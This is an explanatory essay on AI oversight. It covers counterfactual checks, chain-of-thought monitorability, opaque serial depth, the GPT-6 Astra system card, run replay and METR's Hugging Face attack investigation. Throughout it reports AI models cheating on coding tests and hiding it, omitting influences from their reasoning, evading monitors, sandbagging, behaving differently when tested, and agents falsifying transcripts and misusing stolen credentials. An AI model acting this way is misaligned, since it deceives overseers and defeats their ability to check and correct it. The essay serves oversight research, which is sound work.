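| $120,000 | $90,000 | $115,000 |

Agent A ignores the rival's secret bid, while Agent B always undercuts it by $5,000. If the rival bid $95,000, both agents recommend $90,000, so no one can tell them apart from that output. The claim that the secret made no difference is about what the agent would have recommended in another run, with a different secret.

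The activations might give strong hints that the secret changed the recommendation, such as active features for "undercut the rival". But a secret in the text a language model is processing normally has at least a small effect on the numbers computed afterward, so finding an effect doesn't show that it was large enough to change the recommendation. The direct way to find out is to change the secret and compute the answer again. The researchers who replaced Texas with California made this kind of comparison.

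One well-chosen comparison is enough to expose Agent B. Clearing Agent A is harder, because it might use the secret only when the rival's bid is above $500,000. The company can avoid the problem with a stricter rule, such as "never open the file with the bid", which an agent can violate in a single run. It could also give the agent a copy of the folder without that file. Either measure rules out some harmless uses of the file, but a monitor or file permissions can enforce it.

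### Why foresight has no general shortcut

With a method for predicting any computation much faster than running it, an overseer could stop every bad run early. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, implies that no such method exists. Roughly, the theorem says that computers can solve some problems within a large limit on the number of steps that they can't solve within a much smaller one.

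The argument behind it is short. Suppose somebody has built a predictor that takes any program and any input and works out, within one million steps, whether the program will answer "yes" within ten million. An engineer can then write a contrary program that works as follows:

1. It receives the text of some program.
2. It asks the predictor whether that program, working on its own text, will answer "yes" within ten million steps.
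3. It gives the opposite answer.

The contrary program needs little more than a million steps, so it finishes well within the limit. When the engineer gives the program its own text as input, it outputs the opposite of the predictor's verdict, so the predictor is wrong either way. The same construction defeats any predictor that is much faster than the runs it predicts, although exactly how much faster it must be depends on how one counts steps.

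This worst-case result shows that every fast predictor fails on some program, and the program in the proof is built only to make the predictor fail. It doesn't show that any particular agent is hard to predict. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 takes about a million steps, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the result, 500,000,500,000, in three steps. And if the file-tidying agent has no permission to send email, an overseer who knows nothing about its reasoning can still predict that it won't send any.

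Language models are partly predictable too. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023), Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias had a small model predict several tokens ahead and a large model check those predictions all at once. Because the small model was often right, this made the large model two to three times faster without changing the distribution of its outputs. Such predictions would be less helpful for oversight, since a harmful command may be just what a small model fails to predict.

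The theorem is also stated in steps rather than seconds, so an overseer with a computer ten times as fast as the agent's can run a copy ahead of the agent and see what it will do. This works as long as the run is closed, meaning that it takes no outside input after it starts. If the agent will read messages that colleagues haven't written yet, the copy will run out of input.

Worst cases matter more to a control argument, which assumes bad aims, than to a forecast of ordinary behavior. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can plant a hidden trigger that changes the output of certain simple kinds of network. If a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no feasible test will find the trigger, even if the tester has every weight. The proof does not cover large language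 models, but it shows that access to every weight is not always enough.

The contrary program can defeat the predictor only by consulting it. An agent that could run its overseers' forecasting tool on its own plans would have a similar advantage, so operators have good reason to deny their agents access to such tools.

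## Does it matter whether a model reasons in words or in internal numbers?

Researchers can spend an hour or more working out from activations why a model chose one token, but anyone can read a chain of thought. Suppose two versions of the file-tidying agent run on the same chips at the same speed. One writes "these scans look like duplicates" before it deletes the folder. The other does similar work in its activations and deletes the folder without writing anything first. The employee can get a complete record of both runs, but only the first agent's record contains a sentence she can check by comparing a few scans with the files they supposedly duplicate.

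### Why hard problems push reasoning into text

An ordinary language model can use what it computed for earlier tokens, but it can send a result from its last layer back to its first only by outputting it as a token. A model with 80 layers can therefore do about 80 rounds of computation in a row before it has to output a token. If a problem needs 400 rounds, each building on the one before, the model needs at least five passes and has to carry its intermediate results forward as text.

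People can usually read those results because the model learned to use words by predicting human writing (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026). This gives overseers an unusual opportunity to monitor the text for signs of intent to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers invest in such monitoring, but warns that the opportunity may be fragile.

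In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much reading an agent's chain of thought helps a monitor catch cheating. Their agent cheated on coding tasks, for example by making a program exit before its tests had run. A monitor with access to the chain of thought caught 95 percent of the cheating, compared with 60 percent for a monitor that saw only the agent's actions.

If the argument is right, a model that can't do a task without writing out its reasoning should also have trouble hiding that reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues tested this in 2025 by looking for prompts that would let models evade a monitor on such tasks and still perform well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the models struggled to do both.

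### What the text leaves out

Many harmful decisions take little reasoning, and nothing forces a model to write them down. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers. When the hint led a model to switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

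This doesn't refute the argument about hard problems, because copying a hint takes hardly any computation. But it is a problem for the employee, because deciding to delete a folder may not take much computation either.

Newer models also often left attempted cheating out of their written reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the models did not consistently admit to these attempts when asked, and described them as wrong less than half the time.

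Training can make the omissions worse. When Baker and colleagues penalized their agent for reasoning that looked like cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

A model can also use text for computation unrelated to what the text says. In tests described in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), researchers stopped an OpenAI model from reasoning in writing and added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition mathematics question. Its accuracy rose from 77 percent to about 89 percent. The numbers held no clues, but they gave the model more positions at which to compute.

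Guan, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, measured how much a chain of thought reveals by having one model perform tasks and a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what the first did. The monitor might have to tell whether a hint had changed the first model's answer, which steps that model used to solve a problem, or whether it had cheated. The monitor's score is the share of positive cases it catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears, so a monitor that raises an alarm every time scores zero. Longer chains of thought generally made monitoring more accurate.

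### How a model can reason without writing

A model that reasons in writing conveys at most about 17 bits of information with each token it chooses from a vocabulary of 150,000. If its last layer outputs 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each, that layer holds up to 131,072 bits, and nearly all of them are lost when the model picks a token.

Latent reasoning avoids the loss. In COCONUT, a design from researchers at Meta, the model feeds the last layer's activations back into the first layer instead of picking a token after each pass. It can repeat this many times before it writes anything.

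A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, makes a smaller change. For each token, it works like this:

1. The token's numbers enter a block of layers.
2. The block's output goes back to the start of the same block, and the same weights transform it again.
3. After a set number of loops, the result goes on to the rest of the model, which picks a token.

A typical looped model still writes a chain of thought, but does more computation between one token and the next.

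Looping mainly saves memory. A block of 20 layers that runs four times does about as much arithmetic as 80 distinct layers, but the developer stores only a quarter of the weights. The chip may also spend less time fetching weights, and the model may solve a problem with fewer written tokens.

Estimates of how much computing power looping saves vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. But *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, mentions a long-standing finding that extra weights help more than extra loops for the same amount of computation. One research model with 3.5 billion weights ran up to 64 loops, but the largest looped model in the published literature has 20 billion weights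 and uses only two loops. If this pattern holds at larger scales, developers have little reason to add many loops.

### Measuring what happens between readable steps

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that contains no readable step such as a token. Each operation in the chain needs the result of the one before. They count only simple operations and assume that operations run at the same time whenever possible. Adding eight numbers therefore has a depth of three, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they calculated a depth of at most 11,662.

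Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for ordinary models:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers each layer passes on per token, and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. (Both logarithms are rounded up.) For a model with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86. Looping the whole model multiplies the total by the number of loops, and latent reasoning multiplies it by the number of unwritten steps:

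| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 80 layers, no loops | 80 × 86 | 6,880 |
| 40 layers, looped twice | 40 × 2 × 86 | 6,880 |
| 80 layers, looped four times | 80 × 4 × 86 | 27,520 |
| 80 layers, 1,000 latent steps | 80 × 1,000 × 86 | 6,880,000 |

An ordinary 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens also does about 6.9 million operations in sequence, but it produces a readable token after every 6,880 operations. The small looped model can do no more unwritten reasoning than the ordinary one. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the chain of thought, and that making a model larger can also reduce how much it needs to write.

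The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over repeated passes, carrying activations along with the drafts. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can't interpret the intermediate states, but only 1.1 times if they can.

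Low depth also doesn't guarantee that the text is honest or even legible. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count a chain of thought as readable even if later training has garbled it, so that a developer can calculate the depth before training starts. The measure is therefore useful for deciding which models to build, but it can't replace testing the finished model.

### GPT-6 Astra

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

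OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. The company used the tests of Guan and colleagues, with three kinds of monitor that all saw the model's inputs:

| Monitor | What else it could read | Score on Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | The written reasoning | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
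| Actions only | Tool use and final answers | Higher |
| Full context | Reasoning, actions and results | Lower at most lengths |

The drop happened mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing, before acting. In a few tests, its reasoning was also less informative at the same length. For example, a patient's opinion could shift Astra's answers to health questions while its chain of thought gave a justification that seemed independent of that opinion.

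The better score for monitoring actions alone is only partly encouraging. Astra more often acknowledged in its answers what had influenced them, but in one test the score rose because Astra was worse at hiding a forbidden act.

Astra also has far more control over what it writes while reasoning. Testers told it to follow rules in its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had earlier said it was good news that models did poorly on such tests, because it suggested that they couldn't disguise their reasoning either.

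When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model deliberately underperforming. But Astra needed to write down its reasoning for difficult mathematics problems, and when it secretly worked on them during a coding task, a monitor with the full context detected this every time. This supports the original argument for reading the text, but only for problems that are hard enough.

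OpenAI released Astra partly because it followed restrictions better than its predecessor. In simulations of 54,218 coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitors judged the chain of thought, so some of the improvement may only reflect less revealing reasoning from Astra. Tests based on actions are more convincing. In one set of very hard hacking problems, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked an off-limits system 55.4 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

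### Half an hour of work without a word

UK AISI estimated how difficult a mathematics problem Astra can solve without written reasoning, measured by the time people need for problems the model gets right half the time. The result, published in OpenAI's system card, was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra itself needs only a single pass through its layers. UK AISI cautions that the estimate may be too high because Astra may have remembered some answers if the problems or close copies of them were in its training data.

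*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated the horizon at 8 minutes to an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra did so well on many of the tasks that the researchers had to add ten imaginary, harder sets and assume it would fail them all. Without this assumption, their central estimate was two and a half hours. A commenter objected that Astra might well solve some problems that take two to four hours, and that the data support little more than "somewhere north of 8 minutes".

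Astra's abilities are also uneven. Without written reasoning, it solved 77 percent of the competition mathematics problems, up from 39 percent for GPT-5.5, but only 31 percent of the sudokus, up from 25. Being able to do half an hour of mathematics this way therefore doesn't mean it can do half an hour of planning an escape from a secure system. Still, both estimates point to a large jump, and memorized mathematics problems can't easily explain the gains on abstract puzzles.

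### Is the architecture to blame?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder, but attributed this to reasons that did not depend on architecture. In the system card, OpenAI adds that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

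That statement is about control and does not cover what Astra can do without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that better prediction of text and some architectural changes both improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the text. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

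Critics aren't satisfied with a factor of two because, by a rough calculation, greater depth alone could account for the whole jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, experiments with open models suggested that 1.3 times as many layers double the length of the problems a model can solve without writing. The jump is about 3.1 doublings, which would require only 2.3 times the depth (1.3³·¹). Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4.

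But the rule of 1.3 is unreliable, since deeper models usually differ in other ways too, and a repeated layer probably adds less than a new one. The calculation shows only that architecture could have been a major cause. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the depths of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, raised the different worry that OpenAI might be able to increase the number of loops later with little or no retraining. Others fear that competitors will go further. Geoffrey Irving, another researcher, doubts that a modest limit on depth offers much protection. He says the specialists he has consulted think such a limit has to be very low to rule out much.

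### Keep the text, or learn to do without it?

Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, as did researchers at Redwood Research, Greenblatt's employer at the time. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that the paper recommended that developers publish tests of monitorability and weigh the results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

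One position is that developers should keep models' reasoning in text even if this makes the models less capable or more expensive. In *Suspicious Minds*, Christoph Winter (2026) states the principle that AI must not become more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinize it. Written reasoning also helps people investigate incidents. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could piece together the July attack on Hugging Face.

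Developers may also be able to make the text more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for helping to predict the model's output. This improved monitoring in three models whose written reasoning had become less revealing. Because the method doesn't train against a particular monitor, it is less likely to teach a model to fool one. However, a chain of thought can help predict an action and still leave out the motive.

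The opposing view is that text is becoming less useful for oversight, and that overseers must learn to rely on activations and actions. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely be unable to do the job OpenAI now uses it for, and finds no promising backup. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) supports the first half of that prediction. It reports that, in UK AISI's tests of new models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. If better prediction of text is one of the causes, as OpenAI found, developers can't stop the decline just by avoiding loops.

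Limiting opaque depth still seems worthwhile, because developers give up little by doing so as long as the most efficient large models use few loops. If someone showed that thousands of latent steps make a model much more capable, a company that kept to text reasoning would fall behind, and voluntary restraint would probably not last without a rule that applied to its competitors too.

If a model reasons in internal numbers, a control argument can no longer rely on a dangerous plan appearing in the text. This may not matter much for openly destructive acts, because OpenAI found that a monitor given only the model's actions can usually catch them. Activation classifiers can run on every token with little compute, whether or not the model writes anything, but they detect only what their developers trained them to find.

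Deliberately poor work is harder to detect. If an agent tests a safety measure badly on purpose, its actions can look the same as an honest mistake. Its chain of thought might have revealed the intent, but Astra can leave that reasoning out of its chain of thought.

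## Can a run be replayed exactly, and what does a replay show?

An agent that deletes a folder by mistake and one that does it on purpose can leave the same log. An investigator who can't tell which happened may want to replay the run. She could repeat every computation and try to get identical results (exact replay), though this doesn't work with most AI services. She could step through the saved responses of the model and its tools without computing them again (recorded replay). Or she could restart the agent from a chosen point a hundred times, perhaps with something changed, and count how often it deletes the folder (varied replay).

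### Why identical requests get different answers

Software normally picks each token with some randomness, so a second run should differ from the first. Operators can turn the randomness off by always taking the most probable token, but the answers still vary. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Chinese model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with the randomness off. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

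The differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition can depend on its order:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰, so it disappears. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added, so the result is 0.1.

A model computes most of its activations by adding up long lists of products, and the software picks whichever order of addition is fastest for the current workload. As a toy example, suppose a chip has to add 0, 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰ for one user's request. On a busy server, each of the chip's processing units handles a different request and adds its numbers from left to right:

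((0 + 0.1) + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

On a quiet server, some units would be idle, so two of them share the request. Each adds one pair, and the chip combines the results:

(0 + 0.1) + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The user's request was the same both times, but the batch contained a different number of other requests. The content of those other requests makes no difference.

In a real model the rounding errors are tiny, and the same token usually remains the most probable. But when two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can decide between them, and every later token is then generated from different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again mixed with other traffic. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs diverged almost at once.

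The arithmetic in a run is repeatable for a fixed batch, but users can't reproduce the load on the server, which affects how requests are batched. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result each time. This is evidence against the explanation engineers often give, that replays differ because the chip's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

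A closed run may not always give the same outputs at different speeds, because batching changes the order of the additions. An operator who moves an agent to a quieter server, intending to change only the time spent in the queue, may therefore occasionally get a different command from the agent.

### What exact replay costs

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by making the chip add in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. But the chip can't always use the fastest order this way. On a smaller model, a test with 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

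Later work describes this as a slowdown of 61.5 percent, measured as added running time (42 ÷ 26 = 1.615). That is a 38 percent loss of output per second (1 − 26 ÷ 42). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34.35 percent in SGLang, a popular program for running models, or a 26 percent loss of output per second. LMSYS used a different workload, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to better software.

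Gond and colleagues then measured SGLang's output directly. They found that exact mode was particularly wasteful when few users needed it, because one such request forced the whole batch into the slower mode:

| Test | Ordinary mode | Exact mode | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short answers | 26 seconds | 42 seconds | 38% |
| LMSYS, average of six tests | 1 (relative time) | 1.34 | 26% |
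| Gond and colleagues, SGLang, every request exact | varies by workload | varies by workload | 24–36% |
| Gond and colleagues, SGLang, one request in 11 exact | 931 tokens per second | 415 tokens per second | 55% |
| Gond and colleagues, their own method, one in 11 exact | 931 tokens per second | 911 tokens per second | 2% |

Their method, LLM-42, makes only selected requests exact:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens at full speed, mixed with any other traffic.
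2. It runs those tokens through the model again in a group of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the second result at that point, and continues from there.

Checking adds little overhead because models process existing text faster than they generate new text, and disagreements are rare. Even when every request needed exact output, the server recomputed at most 11 percent of the tokens, and far fewer on most workloads.

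*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of large Chinese models, goes further and calls the overhead "negligible" for one part of the computation, the step that mixes information from different positions in the text while the model is generating. For the multiplications, it says DeepSeek's exact version matches or beats the standard method in most major scenarios. The report gives no figure for the whole system, and DeepSeek was describing its own work. Still, it suggests that a developer willing to rewrite its software for exactness may lose very little speed.

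The operator can also leave the randomness on and save the seed, a number from which the software derives its random choices, so that the software can make the same choices again. In 50 trials with fixed settings, LMSYS got as many as 18 different outputs in ordinary mode and one in exact mode.

A replay would mainly let an investigator check a record. If an operator claims that a certain model wrote a certain answer, someone with the same weights, software and type of chip can compute the answer again and compare. A difference would show that the operator had changed something or described the setup wrongly. The comparison can't show whether the input was genuine, though, because if the log contains a false tool result, the model will respond to it the same way again.

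Exact replay is less helpful for explaining a decision. If an agent deleted a folder, the replay reproduces the deletion but doesn't show why the agent did it. An investigator can examine the agent's activations with tools that weren't in use during the original run, but she rarely needs an exact replay for that, because feeding the saved text back through the model gives nearly the same activations. The operator has to switch exact mode on before the run, so it makes most sense for runs that are likely to matter later, such as those of agents that can make payments or delete data.

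### Replaying an agent from its records

An agent's run also depends on information from outside the model, so repeating the model's arithmetic isn't enough to reproduce it. The investigator needs the results that the tools returned during the original run. If the operator also saved the model's responses, the investigator can replay the run without running the model.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes software that saves each model and tool response under a code computed from the request. When the agent's program makes the same request during a replay, the software returns the saved response. In a demonstration, an agent researched three companies with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Anyone can rebuild that run in under 30 seconds without calling a model, and trace each claim in the agent's reports to the call that produced it.

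Recording a run takes little time or storage. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) found that recording each step took 23 millionths of a second, compared with about three seconds for a call to a small model on a laptop. Each step took up at most 1.44 kilobytes, although an agent that reads long files would need much more. Privacy may be a bigger problem, because the records can include customers' data and passwords. Chawla and Koul's software removes such details before saving anything, which protects people but could also remove something an investigator needs.

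A recorded replay reproduces one run and can't show what else might have happened. The replay looks the same whether the agent would delete the folder in 99 runs out of 100 or in only one. Nakajima describes replay as rebuilding a log that already exists, "never a claim that running the agent is reproducible".

For the same reason, a full recorded replay can't test a repair. Chawla and Koul describe an agent that is asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares and instead sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer then adds a limit on the size of a sale. A replay that returns every saved response will include the confirmation of the $190,000 sale whether or not the new limit works. In all six of their test incidents, this kind of replay reported a failure both before and after the repair.

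They get around this by replaying only part of the record. The model's original instruction to sell 1,000 shares comes from the log, but the trading tool and everything after it run live with the new code. The test then fails without the limit and passes with it, as it did for all six incidents. To see how much such tests can catch, they made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests caught 51, including every change that let the original harmful action through. No test built from these recordings could catch 110 of the others, because each recording contains only one input.

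A company could use this kind of replay to check whether a new gate would have stopped a past accident, but it would learn little about whether the gate would stop a slightly different one in future. The evidence is also limited, because all six incidents were short and used simulated model responses, and the same people wrote the incidents, the repairs and the tests.

### Running it again with something changed

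To find out what else an agent might have done, the investigator has to let the model choose again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) proposes using these repeated choices to find the step that caused a failure. That step is often not the one that did the damage. When a support agent wrongly pays a refund, for instance, the payment may just carry out a decision the agent made one step earlier. Such decisions are hard to find by reading the log. On one benchmark Shah cites, the best method identified the right step only about 14 percent of the time.

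Shah's method keeps the run as it was up to a chosen step, lets the model choose that step again, and continues from there to a new ending. It does this many times for each step. For the file-tidying agent, which deleted the folder in the original run, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Point from which the agent chooses again | Runs that delete the folder |
|---|---|
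| Listing the folders | 20 of 100 |
| Opening two of the scans | 22 of 100 |
| Concluding that the scans are duplicates | 24 of 100 |
| Issuing the delete command | 99 of 100 |

Choosing again at any of the first three points usually saves the folder, but that doesn't mean all three caused the deletion. An agent that lists the folders again also gets another chance to judge the scans correctly later. Shah therefore looks for the last point at which a new choice still makes a clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment. Here it is the conclusion that the scans are duplicates, after which the agent almost always deletes the folder.

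This rule can mislead when a failure requires two mistakes at once. For example, the agent might delete the folder only if it misjudges the scans and also skips a check for backups. Correcting either mistake would prevent the loss, so each looks fully responsible. For such cases, Shah averages a step's effect over many combinations of holding the other steps fixed or letting them vary. In a test with two equally responsible steps and one irrelevant step, this method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the responsible steps and almost nothing to the third. Shah tested both methods only on artificial cases with known answers, which is a sensible start but doesn't show how well they work on long runs.

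Running an agent several times on the same case can reveal differences that don't appear in its final decisions. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analyzed 2,957 runs of agents on made-up financial tasks. One agent, which dealt with faulty data, reached the same decision in all three runs on 84 percent of cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26 percent. In a case where a trade had a negative price, all three runs quarantined the record, but only one called the tool for alerting a person. A supervisor who compared only the decisions would have missed that difference.

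The 84 percent may be too high, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the agent's answer. Agreement also depends on the number of runs. As Khatchadourian points out, if a system makes the same choice 90 percent of the time, three runs will all agree in 73 percent of cases, but eight runs will all agree in only about 43 percent.

Researchers can restart a model in the middle of its chain of thought as well. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures a sentence's importance by comparing the final answers when the sentence is there with the answers when the model continues with something different in meaning:

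importance = *D*(*p*′ ‖ *p*)

Here *p* gives the probability of each answer with the sentence in place, *p*′ gives the probabilities without it, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the agent deletes the folder in 90 percent of continuations with the sentence and 50 percent without it, the importance is 0.51. If it deletes the folder in 85 percent without the sentence, the importance is 0.01.

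*Thought Anchors* (2025) used this approach on two small reasoning models and found that sentences about planning or uncertainty influenced the answer more than sentences that did a calculation or recalled a fact. A reviewer with little time might therefore start with the sentences about planning or uncertainty, though larger models may behave differently.

*Thought Branches* found that after researchers remove a sentence from a model's chain of thought, the model often expresses the same idea again later. If the agent stops writing "these scans look like duplicates" in one place but writes it two sentences later, the first sentence will seem unimportant even though the idea decides the outcome. The paper therefore also counts how many times researchers have to remove an idea before it stops reappearing, and measures what happens when the idea is absent from the whole chain of thought. An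 idea that keeps coming back is evidence of a stable tendency rather than a fluke of one run.

Varied replay also lets overseers change a secret and see whether the answer changes, which no single run can show. But, like any sampling, it is bad at finding rare behavior. If something happens once in 1,000 runs, 100 restarts have less than a 10 percent chance of showing it. More restarts cost more money. Restarting 100 times from each of 4 points takes 400 partial runs, which cost $40 in total if each generates 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, or $8,000 if each generates 2 million.

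The restarted agent also needs an environment to act in. With real tools, 100 restarts could send 100 emails, so Shah uses simulated tools and leaves out real ones with side effects. A simulation that differs from the original environment can change the agent's choices, and the investigator may then be measuring the effects of the simulation instead of how the agent behaves in the original environment.

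### Testing a new model on old tasks

A developer can also replay past tasks with a new model to learn how it might behave after release. OpenAI published such a method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. OpenAI replayed 1.3 million past conversations with identifying details removed, according to the blogger ngloverr in *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation*. Real requests are messier and more varied than most invented tests, so they can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

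OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra worked similarly, using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It found 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap that chance alone is very unlikely to produce.

Even a sample of this size gives little information about very rare behavior. If monitors had flagged nothing in 54,000 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000 (at the usual 95 percent confidence). For a company with 10 million runs a day, that rate would mean more than 550 incidents daily.

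The old record also stops matching the new run once the new model does something different. If the old model listed a folder and the new one searches it, there is no saved search result to return. Khatchadourian notes that a fixed list of saved responses is therefore not enough, and that a tester needs a rule for requests that aren't on it. The tester might let a program invent a plausible response. In a conversation, the user's saved reply may no longer make sense. As the new run diverges from the old one, less of it is a replay of what happened.

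Invented responses can also reveal that a task is a test. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, and the test then underestimates the danger. Suppose Astra recognized half of the 54,000 tasks as tests and always behaved well in those, while GPT-5.6 Sol recognized none. Astra's 34 flags would then correspond to about 68 in real use, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. So OpenAI's comparison depends on the two models being about equally likely to recognize a test.

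According to ngloverr, OpenAI found that models rarely recognized its replayed conversations as tests. This is encouraging and makes sense because most of the text came from real users. But a model can represent its situation as a test without saying so in its written reasoning, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6, so searching that reasoning could miss some cases. Tasks with tools are also harder to replay convincingly than conversations. OpenAI's system card for Astra lists awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment evaluations. OpenAI also monitors Astra after release whenever customers use it with tools, according to its safety overview, so it doesn't depend on replay alone.

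### What it takes to read the records

Saving a run costs little, but finding out what happened in it can be expensive. METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best public example. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript.

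Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at an average of 2 million each, they would total 2.6 billion tokens, which would take one person about 68 years to read full time. The researchers therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. By the last visit, OpenAI allowed them to process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to get through 2.6 billion in under seven minutes.

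The analysis was fast, but METR calls the agents that did it "often-unreliable." It reports that one overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent had acted deceptively. Together they wrote well over a thousand pages, which the researchers could only spot-check.

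The AI analysts also had a conflict of interest, because about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were, like them, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no sign that the analysts lied but was not confident that it would have noticed. Using a different company's model for some of the reading would have reduced this risk, but would have given that company's system access to confidential records. METR thinks a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

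The choice of records affected the conclusions too. METR first received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it got a broader set and revised its report substantially. Until then, the researchers had thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of the agents' project, but it was an agent's name. To check how complete the broader set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the set covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their main message board.

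Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, and METR could not rule out subtler changes. An investigator should therefore compare a transcript with records from other systems, such as network logs, before relying on it.

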